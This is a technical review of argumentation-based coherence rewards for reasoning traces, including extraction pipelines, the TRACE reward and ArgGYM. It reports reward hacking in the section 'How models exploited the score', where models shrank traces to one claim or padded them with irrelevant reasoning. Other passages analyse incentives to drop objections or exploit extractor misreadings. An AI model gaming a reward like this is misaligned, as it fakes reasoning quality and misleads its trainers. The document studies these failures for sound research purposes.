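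None of these three projects tested its system on reasoning traces, but Lee and colleagues tested models on 31 hand-annotated traces. The best model scored 64.6 at finding and correctly labeling links. Human annotators agreed closely (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.92), so the task is well defined and the errors are mostly the model's. Many of the 14 link labels, such as the one for a step that carries out a plan, don't matter for an argument graph, so accuracy on supports and attacks alone could be quite different. All 31 traces came from one model working on mathematics, physics and chemistry, where other checks already work well. Accuracy on informal arguments, where a coherence reward would be most useful, is less certain.

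Some links need several premises. In the train trace, the arrival time, the walk and the start of the meeting support the conclusion only together. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) therefore tests sets of premises against each step of a trace. It labels a step "supported" if a chain of such sets leads back to the question, and otherwise uses labels such as "unsupported" or "orphan".

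### Unstated premises and the final conclusion

Models, like people, leave out premises that seem obvious. For example, the train trace leaves out the premise that a live board is usually accurate. Pirozelli and colleagues prompted a model to write the missing premises for each inference, and two annotators rated the results 2.86 out of 3 on average.

A harder test gave much worse results. Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed premises and conclusions from real arguments. GPT-4o had to write the missing parts itself and scored an F1 of only 25.8, even though human judges accepted any suitable answer. It mostly copied statements already in the argument. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models probably do better. The removed parts were also often less obvious than the premises people normally leave out.

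Even a perfect tool for this step could undermine a coherence reward, because the better an extractor is at supplying missing premises, the more coherent every trace looks. In the painting example, the extractor might add "north-facing rooms damage paintings", and the recommendation would then have support that the model never gave.

Some methods are stricter. The extraction instructions in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) forbid the annotating model to invent intermediate facts or to link two steps just because they share a topic. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) inserts an explicit placeholder where a derivation needs a premise that the trace doesn't contain. Placeholders seem better suited to a reward, because the scorer can ignore trivial gaps and penalize serious ones. A ban on additions would treat the unstated premise that live boards are reliable the same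 as the unstated premise that north-facing rooms are dangerous.

Identifying the final conclusion is relatively easy. Pirozelli and colleagues' system found it in 92.5% of the textbook arguments, and failed mainly when the conclusion was unstated or the system had merged it with a premise. This step is even easier in traces because they usually set the final answer apart, but the extractor still has to connect the answer "Take the 9:40" to the claim that the train gets there in time.

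### What traces contain that essays don't

The student essays average about 15 units, while QwQ-32B's traces for AIME problems average 456. Lee and colleagues found between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming links per unit, so a trace of that length has several hundred links.

*Self-corrections* are common too. Models in Lee and colleagues' data checked a recent step about 19 times per trace. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. In an argument graph, the correction should attack the earlier step, so that the earlier step drops out and the trace isn't penalized for it. Words like "but" and "wait" don't reliably signal a correction. The instructions in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) count a passage as backtracking only if the model revises or abandons something.

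The extractor also has to distinguish a correction from an unresolved contradiction. If a trace says that the room is damp and later that it is dry, each claim should attack the other. Lee and colleagues use one "attack" label for both cases, and their links always run from earlier to later text, so their graphs have no cycles. Pirozelli and colleagues also rule out cycles. This seriously limits how well such graphs can measure coherence, because the grounded extension of a finite graph without cycles leaves no argument undecided, so every contradiction is treated as resolved. If two notices about the engineering works conflicted, whether the train recommendation was accepted would depend on which way the extractor happened to draw the arrow between them.

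*Abandoned attempts*, like the coach, should not count against the answer. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the wrong steps in traces from reasoning models had no path to the final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong final answer. A scorer can therefore discard everything without a path of supports or attacks to the answer. This would remove the coach but keep the engineering works, because $b$ attacks $a$. The extractor must also recognize assumptions made only to be refuted, as in a proof by contradiction. If it treats them as sincere claims, it will wrongly conclude that the model contradicts itself.

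Repeated claims distort the score unless the extractor merges them, as *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does. If the train trace mentions the live board twice and the graph contains two copies of $d$, their combined support is $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$, and the DF-QuAD strength of $a$ rises from 0.73 to 0.85. If the graph contains two copies of the objection $b$ and the reply attacks only one, the other copy removes $a$ from the grounded extension.

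*Calculations* are reasoning steps but are rarely open to argument. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) doesn't allow pure calculation steps as nodes. This shortens the graph, but it would also hide a mistake in adding the walk to the arrival time. An ordinary program can check arithmetic exactly, so it makes sense to run that check separately and add any error to the graph as an attack.

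### How extraction errors spread

Suppose a graph has 20 links and the extractor gets each one right independently with probability 0.9. The probability that the whole graph is right is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. For a trace with several hundred links, the probability is practically zero.

Fortunately, the score can be right even if the graph is not. The effect of a mistake depends on where it is:

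| Extraction error in the train trace | Does the grounded extension contain $a$? | DF-QuAD strength of $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 0.73 |
| Misses the attack from $c$ on $b$ | no | 0.45 |
| Reads that attack as support | no | 0.33 |
| Misses the support from $d$ for $a$ | yes | 0.43 |
| Reads the attack from $b$ on $a$ as support | yes | 0.83 |

If the extractor misses the link from $c$ to $b$, an objection that the trace answers well will defeat the claim it attacks. If the extractor labels the objection itself as support, the trace scores higher than it should.

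Suppose the extractor misses each of the three links with probability 0.1 and makes no other mistakes. It gets the whole graph right 73% of the time, but the grounded verdict on $a$ is right 91% of the time. The verdict is wrong only if the extractor finds the objection and misses the reply, which happens with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

These errors penalize traces for raising objections, even though the formalism doesn't penalize answered ones. If a trace raises five objections and answers each one, its conclusion stays in the grounded extension with probability $0.91^5 \approx 0.62$, whereas a trace with no objections always keeps its conclusion there unless the extractor invents an attack. A model in training would therefore get more reward by not raising objections. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real ones aren't. An extractor may misread the same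 phrasing every time, and a model could learn to use phrasing that the extractor misreads in its favour.

Tracking uncertainty can soften these effects. The extraction prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) requires a confidence between 0 and 1 for each link and excludes links below 0.3. A scorer could sample many graphs according to these confidences and average the results. This would help only if the confidences were reasonably accurate.

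### Minimal Dialectical Quality: a complete pipeline

Rocha and colleagues built a system that takes in a text and outputs a judgement of its coherence. It measures a property they call *Minimal Dialectical Quality*, which a text has if it can "internally support its main points" with cogent arguments and effectively rebut any counterarguments it mentions. The system judges only the text, without checking facts or assessing style, so the property is very close to coherence as defined above.

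MiDiQE has three parts. The mining module extracts the units and links. A second module estimates the quality of the supports for and attacks on each claim. A reasoning module then turns the graph into a probabilistic logic program, in which a claim is acceptable if its supports hold and the attacks on it fail. The program computes the probability that all the main claims are justified and compares it with a threshold, such as 50%. For example, suppose a text seems to have two main claims. The mining module assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 that they are main claims, and they are acceptable with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The text then scores $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 0.52$, just above the 50% threshold.

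Rocha and colleagues tested MiDiQE on the student essays against correct answers calculated from scores that human annotators had given to the main claims, their supports, the counterarguments and the rebuttals. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With human annotations in place of the first two modules, the reasoning module reached 0.67. Agreement fell to 0.56 with predicted quality scores, and to 0.32 when the graph was predicted as well. Mining errors therefore lowered agreement about twice as much as errors in judging quality, even though the mining module was among the best available for these essays. The full system still beat language models trained to predict the score directly, the best of which averaged 0.22.

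For example, one essay's main claim is that governments should decide punishments case by case. It also argues that fixed punishments save judges' time and reduce the gap between rich and poor, without answering these points. The mining module labelled both points as supports, so the graph contained no attack on the main claim, and MiDiQE accepted an essay it should have rejected.

Rocha and colleagues also tested MiDiQE on essays by an early version of ChatGPT, which two annotators had rated for contradictions, repetition and irrelevant content. Essays that argued well for false claims counted as good. MiDiQE reached an F1 of 81.2 at separating good essays from bad ones, against 72.3 for DeepSeek-R1. This is encouraging because the ratings did not come from the system's own definition of quality. The score is probably somewhat optimistic, since Rocha and colleagues used the same essays to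 choose between their two best configurations. Polished essays are also easier to assess than reasoning traces full of corrections and dead ends.

MiDiQE would need changes before it could score traces. Its logic program requires every supporter of a claim to be acceptable, so it rejects a conclusion if one reason is defeated, even when the other reasons are good. It rejected one essay this way even with correct inputs, although the human annotators considered the defeated point minor. Such errors would probably be more common in traces, which often include weak reasons alongside strong ones.

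### Checking the graph

One safeguard is to have a second language model review each graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested this in October 2026 on 112 short texts with human-made graphs. They damaged the graphs by removing a required field, duplicating an identifier, adding a link to a nonexistent node or creating a circular chain of support. The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught between 96% and 100% of each kind of damage. But it flagged 9.8% of the undamaged graphs, and its verdict on 6.2% of them changed when it reviewed the same graph again. An ordinary program caught all the damage with no false alarms, in about a millisecond instead of nearly three seconds.

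It makes sense to use ordinary programs for structural checks, but a language model or a person still has to judge whether the engineering works really count against the train. The graphs in this study had at most ten nodes and came from human texts, so the reviewer might do worse on a long trace. In training, an inconsistent reviewer could also lead to different rewards for equally good traces.

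Some advice that makes sense for argument mining is wrong for a coherence reward. Bąba and Chudziak suggest flagging a graph for further review if its main claim is defeated. Pirozelli and colleagues, whose system produced quite different graphs from run to run, suggest generating several and keeping the most coherent. Both suggestions assume that the original text is coherent and the extractor made the mistake. A coherence reward is meant to test that first assumption, and a pipeline that keeps extracting graphs until the conclusion stands would give an incoherent trace a good score.

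### Asking the model to declare its own structure

The alternative is to have the model write its argument in a structured format, such as LARA or the argument-mapping notation Argdown. A program can then read the claims and links without parsing errors. Models can follow such formats reliably if the rules are explicit. When Bąba and Chudziak had a model generate graphs, it never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list of permitted values, but 21% of the graphs contained an invalid entry in a field that had only an informal instruction.

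The output format can affect the quality of the content. In *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please*, de Wynter and Yuan tested GPT-4 in 2024 on matching criticisms in peer reviews with the authors' replies. It scored 53.8 when it returned the matching text, but 9.9, worse than guessing, when it had to fill in a table of zeros and ones. Current models probably handle awkward formats much better, but a designer should still check that the format doesn't make the reasoning worse.

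A bigger problem is that the structured version may not match the reasoning. Suppose the model notes in its free-form trace that the 9:40 doesn't run on Saturdays and never answers this objection. It then writes a summary with $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that omits the objection, and the summary gets full marks. A program can confirm that every claim in the summary also appears in the trace, which catches invented claims but not omitted ones. The designer again needs an extractor to catch omissions, but the task is easier because the extractor only has to find objections missing from the summary. The model could instead do all its reasoning in the structured format, which removes the need for a separate summary but may make it harder to explore and backtrack.

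Even an exact graph of the trace describes the text, not necessarily the process that produced the answer. Lee and colleagues compared their graphs with a measure of causal influence, defined as how much the model's predictions for a later step change when an earlier step is hidden. For QwQ-32B on AIME problems, this measure predicted the links in the graph barely better than picking the nearest earlier steps.

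## Scoring the roles of sentences: the TRACE reward

Extractors make most of their mistakes when they link claims to one another. *TRACE* avoids this step. Yundong Kim and Heyoung Yang of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI) presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. A small classifier labels each sentence of a reasoning trace with the role it plays in an argument, and a fixed formula scores the sequence of labels. Kim and Yang also trained a model with this score as part of its reward, so their work directly tests whether an argumentation-based reward helps.

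### Toulmin's model and the eight labels

Six of the eight labels come from Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. *Data* support a *claim*, and a *warrant* is the general principle that justifies inferring the claim from the data. *Backing* supports the warrant, a *qualifier* expresses how strongly the data support the claim, and a *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the warrant doesn't apply. In ASPIC+ terms, data are premises, a warrant is roughly a defeasible rule, and Toulmin's rebuttal is closer to undercutting than to rebutting.

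Kim and Yang added two labels based on the psychologist John Flavell's work on metacognition, or thinking about thinking. *Monitoring* covers self-checks and noticed errors, and *evaluation* covers judgements about whether the reasoning is right. The examples below are invented, and the last column gives the classifier's F1 for each label, where 1 is perfect.

| Label | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
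| Claim | The 9:40 will be on time. | 0.662 |
| Data | The live board shows no delay. | 0.663 |
| Warrant | A train with no delay on the board normally arrives on time. | 0.547 |
| Backing | The board takes its times from the signalling system. | 0.685 |
| Qualifier | Probably. | 0.821 |
| Rebuttal | But a signal could fail on the way. | 0.619 |
| Monitoring | Wait, let me check the date. | 0.675 |
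| Evaluation | That reasoning is sound. | 0.654 |

The classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a language model with 184 million parameters. Kim and Yang trained it on about 100,000 sentences that larger models had labelled. It reads one sentence at a time and can give it several labels, or none if the sentence is something like "Hmm". It takes about two seconds per trace on a GPU, while a judge model with 7 billion parameters takes about four.

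To test the classifier, three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand. Their chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.672, and the classifier's average F1 against their labels was 0.666. Kim and Yang take this as a sign that the classifier is close to the limit set by human disagreement. But the two measures are different, so similar scores don't show this.

The classifier scores lowest on warrants, the inferences that connect evidence to a claim, probably because writers tend to leave them out. The McDaniel College Writing Center calls the warrant "rarely explicit" in its guide to Toulmin's terms. The classifier scores highest on qualifiers, or hedges, because words such as "probably" mark them.

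It also counts some confident sentences as qualified, because its definition of a qualifier includes expressions of certainty. On the model's download page (KISTI's *TRACE-DeBERTa-v3-base*), the sentence "Therefore, I conclude that the hypothesis is correct" gets a probability of 0.95 for claim and 0.82 for qualifier. A sentence gets every label with a probability above 0.5, so this one gets both.

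### From labels to a score

The first part of the score, *state validity*, measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved sets. The list has five single labels (claim, data, warrant, backing and evaluation) and five pairs (claim with data, claim with evaluation, data with warrant, warrant with backing, and backing with evaluation). The match between a sentence's label set $l_i$ and an approved set $s$ is their Jaccard similarity $J$, the number of labels they share divided by the number of labels that appear in either. Each sentence gets its best match, and state validity is the average over all $N$ sentences:

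$$V_{\text{state}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{s}\, J(l_i, s)$$

A sentence labelled only as a claim scores 1. A sentence labelled as both a claim and a qualifier scores 0.5, because one of its two labels matches the approved set "claim". A sentence labelled only as monitoring, qualifier or rebuttal scores 0, as does a sentence with no label.

The second part, *transition coherence*, depends on which labels follow which. Good transitions include data, warrant or backing followed by a claim, a claim followed by backing or evaluation, and monitoring or a rebuttal followed by a claim. Bad transitions are those in which expressions of doubt follow one another, such as monitoring followed by a qualifier, or a qualifier followed by a rebuttal. All other transitions are neutral. If adjacent sentences have several labels each, every pairing counts, while unlabelled sentences drop out. The formula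 is

$$C_{\text{trans}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{\text{good}} - N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + 1\right)$$

and the final score is

$$\text{TRACE} = 0.7\,V_{\text{state}} + 0.3\,C_{\text{trans}}$$

Kim and Yang put more weight on state validity because they think individual sentences have to be well formed before their order matters. Here is an invented trace with its labels:

> Damp damages oil paint. [backing] So the painting should leave the north room. [claim] Wait, let me check that. [monitoring] I'm not certain. [qualifier] The painting should leave the north room. [claim]

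Three of the five sentences score 1 and two score 0, so state validity is 0.6. Of the four transitions, backing to claim is good, monitoring to qualifier is bad and the other two are neutral, so transition coherence is 0.5. The trace scores $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.57$.

Deleting the two sentences of doubt leaves the argument for moving the painting unchanged but raises state validity to 1. One of the two remaining transitions is good and the other is neutral, so transition coherence is 0.75 and the score is 0.925.

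TRACE penalizes useful checks as well as the sentences of doubt in this example, which achieve nothing and perhaps deserve a penalty. If we delete only "I'm not certain", a claim directly follows the monitoring sentence, a pattern Kim and Yang list as "productive self-correction". The score is then 0.775, still well below 0.925, because the monitoring sentence itself has a state validity of 0.

### Objections without links

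The score has a bigger problem with objections. Suppose a short version of the train trace gives the arrival time, raises the engineering works as an objection, replies that they ended yesterday, cites the live board and recommends the 9:40. Reasonable labels would be data, rebuttal, data, data and claim. The table compares TRACE scores with the grounded extension.

| Version of the trace | Does the grounded extension contain the recommendation? | TRACE |
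|---|---|---|
| Objection and reply | yes | 0.748 |
| Objection, with an irrelevant fact instead of a reply | no | 0.748 |
| Objection, no reply | no | 0.725 |
| No objection | yes | 0.925 |

Answering the objection adds only 0.023 to the score, and any other fact in the same place would add as much. Leaving the objection out adds 0.2, so a model trained on this score would have a strong incentive to avoid objections and almost none to answer them.

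Contradictions don't affect the score either. "The room is damp. The room is dry. Move the painting" is two sentences of data and a claim, so it scores 0.925. "The room faces north. The frame is gilt. Move the painting" gets the same score, though neither fact supports the conclusion. In KISTI's announcement of the method (2026), Yang said that TRACE can explain "at which stage uncertainty or self-contradiction occurred", but TRACE has no label for contradiction, and its classifier can't compare two sentences. TRACE also never checks whether the answer matches the conclusion. It therefore doesn't measure any of the three parts of coherence defined earlier, and is closer to a measure of smooth flow.

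One of Kim and Yang's case studies illustrates the problem. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to diagnose a 22-year-old man with six weeks of psychotic symptoms. It correctly chose schizophreniform disorder, but its trace scored only 0.42. Kim and Yang attribute the low score to "cognitive stalling" and think the model probably recalled the answer instead of deducing it. However, the trace includes the requirement that symptoms last one to six months, and it rules out brief reactive psychosis because there was no stressor and schizophrenia because that requires more than six months of symptoms. Excluding alternatives is a normal part of diagnosis. Kim and Yang marked both exclusions as valid steps, yet each had a state validity of 0 because the classifier had labelled it a rebuttal.

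High scores for wrong answers are less surprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 on a chemistry question that it got wrong. It assumed that oxygen reacts faster in acid and reasoned coherently from there. Kim and Yang say that TRACE doesn't check facts, and an argument graph on its own doesn't either.

### Penalizing expressed doubt

Toulmin's model doesn't treat doubt as a fault. *The Toulmin pattern*, a summary by the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes data, warrant and qualifier as together supporting the claim. If the evidence is weak, "the train will probably be on time" is a better conclusion than "the train will be on time", but TRACE gives the hedged version half the state validity. The penalty comes from Kim and Yang's own view that repeated hesitation signals confusion.

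*Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), a study of two other training methods, provides some evidence for this view. Under both methods, wrong answers contained more expressions of doubt than right ones. The doubt may not have caused the errors, since models probably hesitate more on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often.

Experiments that add or remove doubt are more useful here. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group from TRACE's, found that most spontaneous doubt is unnecessary. When a reasoning model expressed doubt about its work without an explicit error to prompt it, the work was wrong only about a quarter of the time. But doubt also helped some failed traces recover. The group cut these traces short, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the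 model continue. About 15% then reached the right answer. Without the phrase, fewer recovered, and almost none did when the cut came near the end.

They also trained models on 800 correct solutions that the models themselves had written when told not to express doubt. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 50.0% to 30.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 80.0% to 43.3% for one with 32 billion. The AIME has only 30 questions, so these figures are rough, but accuracy fell for all five models tested.

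The same group ran an experiment even closer to TRACE in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026). During GRPO training, they gave a negative advantage to ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", even in correct responses. The model, a larger one from the same family as the model Kim and Yang trained, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate. TRACE's penalty pushes in the same direction, but more mildly, because it applies to a whole response and competes with a reward for accuracy.

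The harm from suppressing doubt seems to depend on the tasks. The self-distillation study also tested a training method that suppresses doubt as a side effect. With up to 128 different training questions, the method quickly reached high scores on those questions, with much shorter responses. With 512 questions, it fell behind ordinary GRPO, and it did badly on unseen competition problems regardless of the number of training questions. A model can probably do without doubt when it practises one familiar kind of problem, but needs it more when problems are varied and hard. Kim and Yang trained their model on grade-school word problems, where a penalty for doubt is least likely to hurt.

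Removing hedges also makes the traces less useful to readers, because a hedge can alert them to a weak step. Kim, Luo and colleagues warn that training that suppresses hedges indiscriminately may lead models to give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

### Does a higher score go with better answers?

Kim and Yang scored 26,320 traces from seven models on 39 benchmarks. Across the 273 pairs of model and benchmark, the average TRACE score had a correlation of 0.741 with the model's accuracy, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The correlations for simpler measures were much weaker, at −0.147 for trace length, −0.207 for vocabulary diversity, and 0.221 for perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model.

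This comparison favours TRACE because Kim and Yang fitted it to the same benchmark results and didn't tune the simpler measures this way. They tried every arrangement of good and bad transitions and, among those that made theoretical sense, kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. They also chose the 0.7 weight partly for its correlation. The reported 95% confidence interval, from 0.683 to 0.791, doesn't account for this search, and they don't report a correlation for models or benchmarks left out of the search. The correlation on new data is likely to be lower, by an unknown amount.

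A correlation between averages can also reflect the difficulty of the benchmarks. Models' answers to hard questions contain more hesitation and are wrong more often. This would produce a high correlation even if, on any given question, the more hesitant answer were just as likely to be right. The correlations within single models, from 0.78 to 0.91, have the same weakness, because they also compare easy benchmarks with hard ones.

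Comparing different models on the same benchmark avoids this, and the results are mixed. On the AIME, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same average TRACE score (0.581 and 0.582), although their accuracies were 92% and 32%. Across all seven models, the correlation between accuracy and TRACE score is only about 0.3 on the AIME. It is about 0.9 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, largely because one weak model also had a very low TRACE score. Seven models are too few to draw firm conclusions from either correlation.

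Kim and Yang also compared right and wrong answers within six subject areas. Right answers had higher average scores in all of them:

| Area | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 0.071 |
| Computer science and engineering | 0.060 |
| Mathematics and logic | 0.057 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 0.046 |
| Medicine and health | 0.044 |
| Business, economics and law | 0.038 |

These gaps are small compared with differences in style between models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-oss-120B averaged 0.751 and DeepSeek-R1 0.591, although both answered at least 97% of the questions correctly. Difficulty is still a problem here, because the mathematics area, for example, combines easy school questions with the AIME.

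Kim and Yang don't report whether a model's right answers have higher TRACE scores than its wrong answers to the same question, though they had the tools to measure this. That comparison would be the most important evidence for a reward used with GRPO.

For open-ended questions, they tested whether TRACE could predict a judge's preferences. DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answered questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and GPT-4.1 judged which answer was better. The answer whose trace had the higher TRACE score won 64% of the time in mathematics, 56% in coding and 50% in creative writing, the same as chance.

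Even the result for mathematics is weaker than it looks, because picking the shorter trace would have worked almost as well as TRACE. Kim and Yang's length baseline always picked the longer trace and was right 36.8% of the time. Barring ties, the opposite rule would have been right 63.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for TRACE. In coding, TRACE and the shorter-trace rule would have tied at 55.8%, and in creative writing the shorter-trace rule would have done slightly better. DeepSeek-R1 wrote shorter traces on average, so TRACE and the shorter-trace rule may both often have just picked DeepSeek-R1.

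### The training run

For the training experiment, Kim and Yang used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on GSM8K for one pass through the data, using GRPO with four responses per question. The reward was

$$R = 2\,r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{trace}} + r_{\text{len}}, \qquad r_{\text{len}} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(0.2\,N_{\text{sent}})$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{trace}}$ is the TRACE score and $N_{\text{sent}}$ is the number of sentences. The length term is 0.5 for five sentences and about 0.92 for forty, so very long traces gain little more. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, because the other two terms can't add up to 2. But when all four responses are correct, TRACE and length alone determine which ones the model learns from. At the model's starting accuracy, that would happen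 for roughly a third of the questions or more.

A second run used only the accuracy and length terms. Kim and Yang then tested both models on new GSM8K questions and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams:

| Training reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Accuracy and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Accuracy, length and TRACE | 84.69% | 59.90% |

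The model trained with TRACE scores 6.8 points higher on GSM8K and 2.0 points higher on ARC-Challenge than the model trained without it. Kim and Yang highlight the 9.9-point improvement over the starting model on GSM8K, but the model trained without TRACE also improved by 3.1 points, so the fair comparison is between the two trained models.

The GSM8K gain is about 90 more correct answers out of 1,319, which is large for a single change to the reward and too large to explain by a lucky choice of test questions. The ARC-Challenge gain is 23 more correct answers out of 1,172, about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

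Training also varies from run to run, and Kim and Yang report one result per reward, without repeated runs or error bars. *What Broke &amp; Why* reports that accuracy varied between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that much variation, a reliable test of a 5-point gain takes 16 runs, and a test of a 2-point gain takes about 99. By the same formula, a 6.8-point gain takes about nine. Results on GSM8K may vary less, but one run per reward can't show whether they do.

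*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several published models trained from the same starting model with reinforcement learning. Only one, DeepScaleR, was robustly better than the starting model across benchmarks. Another project had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but the retest found no significant improvement. These results are a reason to be cautious about TRACE, but they don't refute it, because the retests mostly used small sets of competition problems, which give noisier results than GSM8K.

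The experiment also lacks a placebo, meaning a reward that varies like TRACE but carries no information about the trace. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses a simple one that rewards each response based on a coin flip. Such a control is worth running because rewards unrelated to correctness can still change a model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes how random rewards can alter the variety of a model's outputs. It also notes that the measured accuracy of Qwen's mathematics models, from which the model tested here descends, depends heavily on prompt format.

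A good placebo for TRACE would give each response the score of another response picked at random. A second control would be a plain penalty for words such as "maybe" and "wait". If that produced the same 6.8 points, Toulmin's categories would be adding nothing. This is a serious possibility because the classifier detects hedges best. Small reasoning models often repeat the same reasoning on easy problems, and a reward that discourages this could help them finish with a clear answer without improving their arguments.

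Kim and Yang say that the shared length term kept the two trained models' traces comparable in length, but they don't report the lengths. Their preliminary experiments showed that TRACE on its own strongly favours short traces, so the model trained with it may still have written shorter ones.

### How models exploited the score

In those preliminary experiments, Kim and Yang tried leaving out parts of the reward. With TRACE alone, the traces quickly shrank to a single claim followed by minimal evidence, with no hedging. The formula makes this predictable. A claim followed by one sentence of backing has a state validity of 1, and its only transition is good, so it gets a perfect score:

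> The answer is 12. Addition doesn't depend on order.

A longer argument can't score higher, and every extra sentence is a chance to lose points.

Adding the length term stopped the collapse, but the model then wrote long, well-structured reasoning that had nothing to do with the question. This failure also follows from the formula. Repeating the two sentences above twenty times would still get a perfect TRACE score, because a claim followed by backing and backing followed by a claim are both good transitions. With the length bonus, the forty sentences would score 1.92 out of 2. The classifier reads each sentence separately, without the question, so neither repetition nor irrelevance lowers the score.

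Kim and Yang say that adding the accuracy reward "mitigated" both problems. A model that writes irrelevant text will usually get the answer wrong and lose 2 points, more than it could gain from TRACE and length. But Kim and Yang don't report how often either pattern remained. The accuracy reward also doesn't discourage empty or repetitive sentences around a correct calculation, which the model has plenty of room for on easy problems.

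They also did not evaluate the trained models' traces in any other way. The rise in accuracy could have come from better arguments or from the same arguments without the hesitation. Blind ratings of the two trained models' traces for unsupported steps and unanswered objections would help distinguish these explanations.

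## Rewarding success at argumentation tasks that an engine can check

Developers can avoid the weaknesses of TRACE's classifier by giving the model argumentation problems and checking its answers with a symbolic engine, a program that applies the formal definitions exactly. Each problem includes the graph, so it doesn't need to be extracted from a trace, and polished wording doesn't increase the reward. Training on mathematics and deductive proofs already works this way.

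However, this is still an outcome reward, so the model can write anything before its answer. The problems are also very different from the questions people normally ask. This training will make ordinary traces more coherent only if learning to get the answers right also improves the written reasoning, and that improvement carries over from formal problems to ordinary language.

### Learning to compute the grounded extension

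The simplest problems use Dung's abstract frameworks. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B to find the grounded extension. They did not use an engine's verdict as a reward. Instead, a program generated 60,000 training problems with 6 to 25 arguments each and wrote out the solutions, which the models learned to reproduce. For the train trace, a solution in this style would be:

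> Nothing attacks $c$ or $d$, so we accept both. We reject $b$ because $c$, which we accepted, attacks it. We accept $a$ because its only attacker, $b$, is rejected.

On new graphs of the same sizes, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 31% to 97% and Llama3's from 18% to 95%. An answer counted as correct only if the whole extension was right. GPT-4o, which received instructions for the algorithm but no training, reached 54%.

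The written steps mattered most on graphs with 26 to 35 arguments, which were larger than any in training:

| What the training solutions contained | Qwen2.5 | Llama3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68% | 58% |
| Answer and the result of each step | 72% | 66% |
| Answer, results and the reason for each step | 85% | 80% |

On graphs of familiar size, the explanations made little difference. High accuracy on familiar problems is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the general procedure. This is a concern for any reward based only on answers, although a model trained with one can at least learn to write out its own steps.

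Some of the remaining errors were failures of coherence, such as accepting an argument in one step and treating it as rejected in a later one. Others were simpler, like inventing an attack or stopping too early. Li and colleagues did not test whether the training improved reasoning about anything other than graphs, and left turning real situations into graphs for future work.

### ArgGYM's twelve tasks

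ArgGYM, which Deveci and colleagues released in September 2026, uses ASPIC+, so its problems also contain premises, rules and preferences. A program generates a random list of these elements, called a theory, using meaningless codes such as "ls2" for the claims. It then checks that the theory contains the feature the task is meant to test, and the PyArg engine computes the accepted claims. The program discards any theory that fails at either step. ArgGYM has fifteen levels, with longer chains of inference and more interacting attacks in the later ones.

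Six tasks require *analysis*. In the status task, the model labels claims as justified, overruled or undecided under grounded semantics. The semantics task is similar but uses several rules of acceptance, including preferred semantics. In the claim-chain task, the model lists the premises and rules behind an accepted claim. In defeat diagnosis, it finds every point at which the support for a claim fails. The perturbation task is to predict which statuses will change after an update, and the formalization task is to translate an English description into a formal theory.

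The other six tasks require *construction*, which means adding lines to a theory to produce a given result. The model may have to get an accepted claim rejected (attack), get an attacked claim accepted (defence), or do both at once for two different claims. In the counter-argument task, it must get the opposite of an accepted claim accepted. A second version also lets it add strict rules. In the last task, it can add only preferences.

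For most analysis tasks, the answer must match the correct one exactly. A formalization passes if it gives every claim the same status as the original theory, even if its rules look different. For construction tasks, the program adds the model's lines to the theory and runs the engine again. Any permitted solution passes if it produces the required statuses, doesn't make the theory accept both a claim and its opposite, and is at most twice as long as the shortest solution the generator found.

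A bug in the engine would corrupt every reward, so Deveci and colleagues repeated 11,400 evaluations with Arg2P, an engine that other researchers had written independently. Both engines gave every claim the same status. They handle duplicate rules differently, but this changed only three verdicts in a check of 17,640 model answers.

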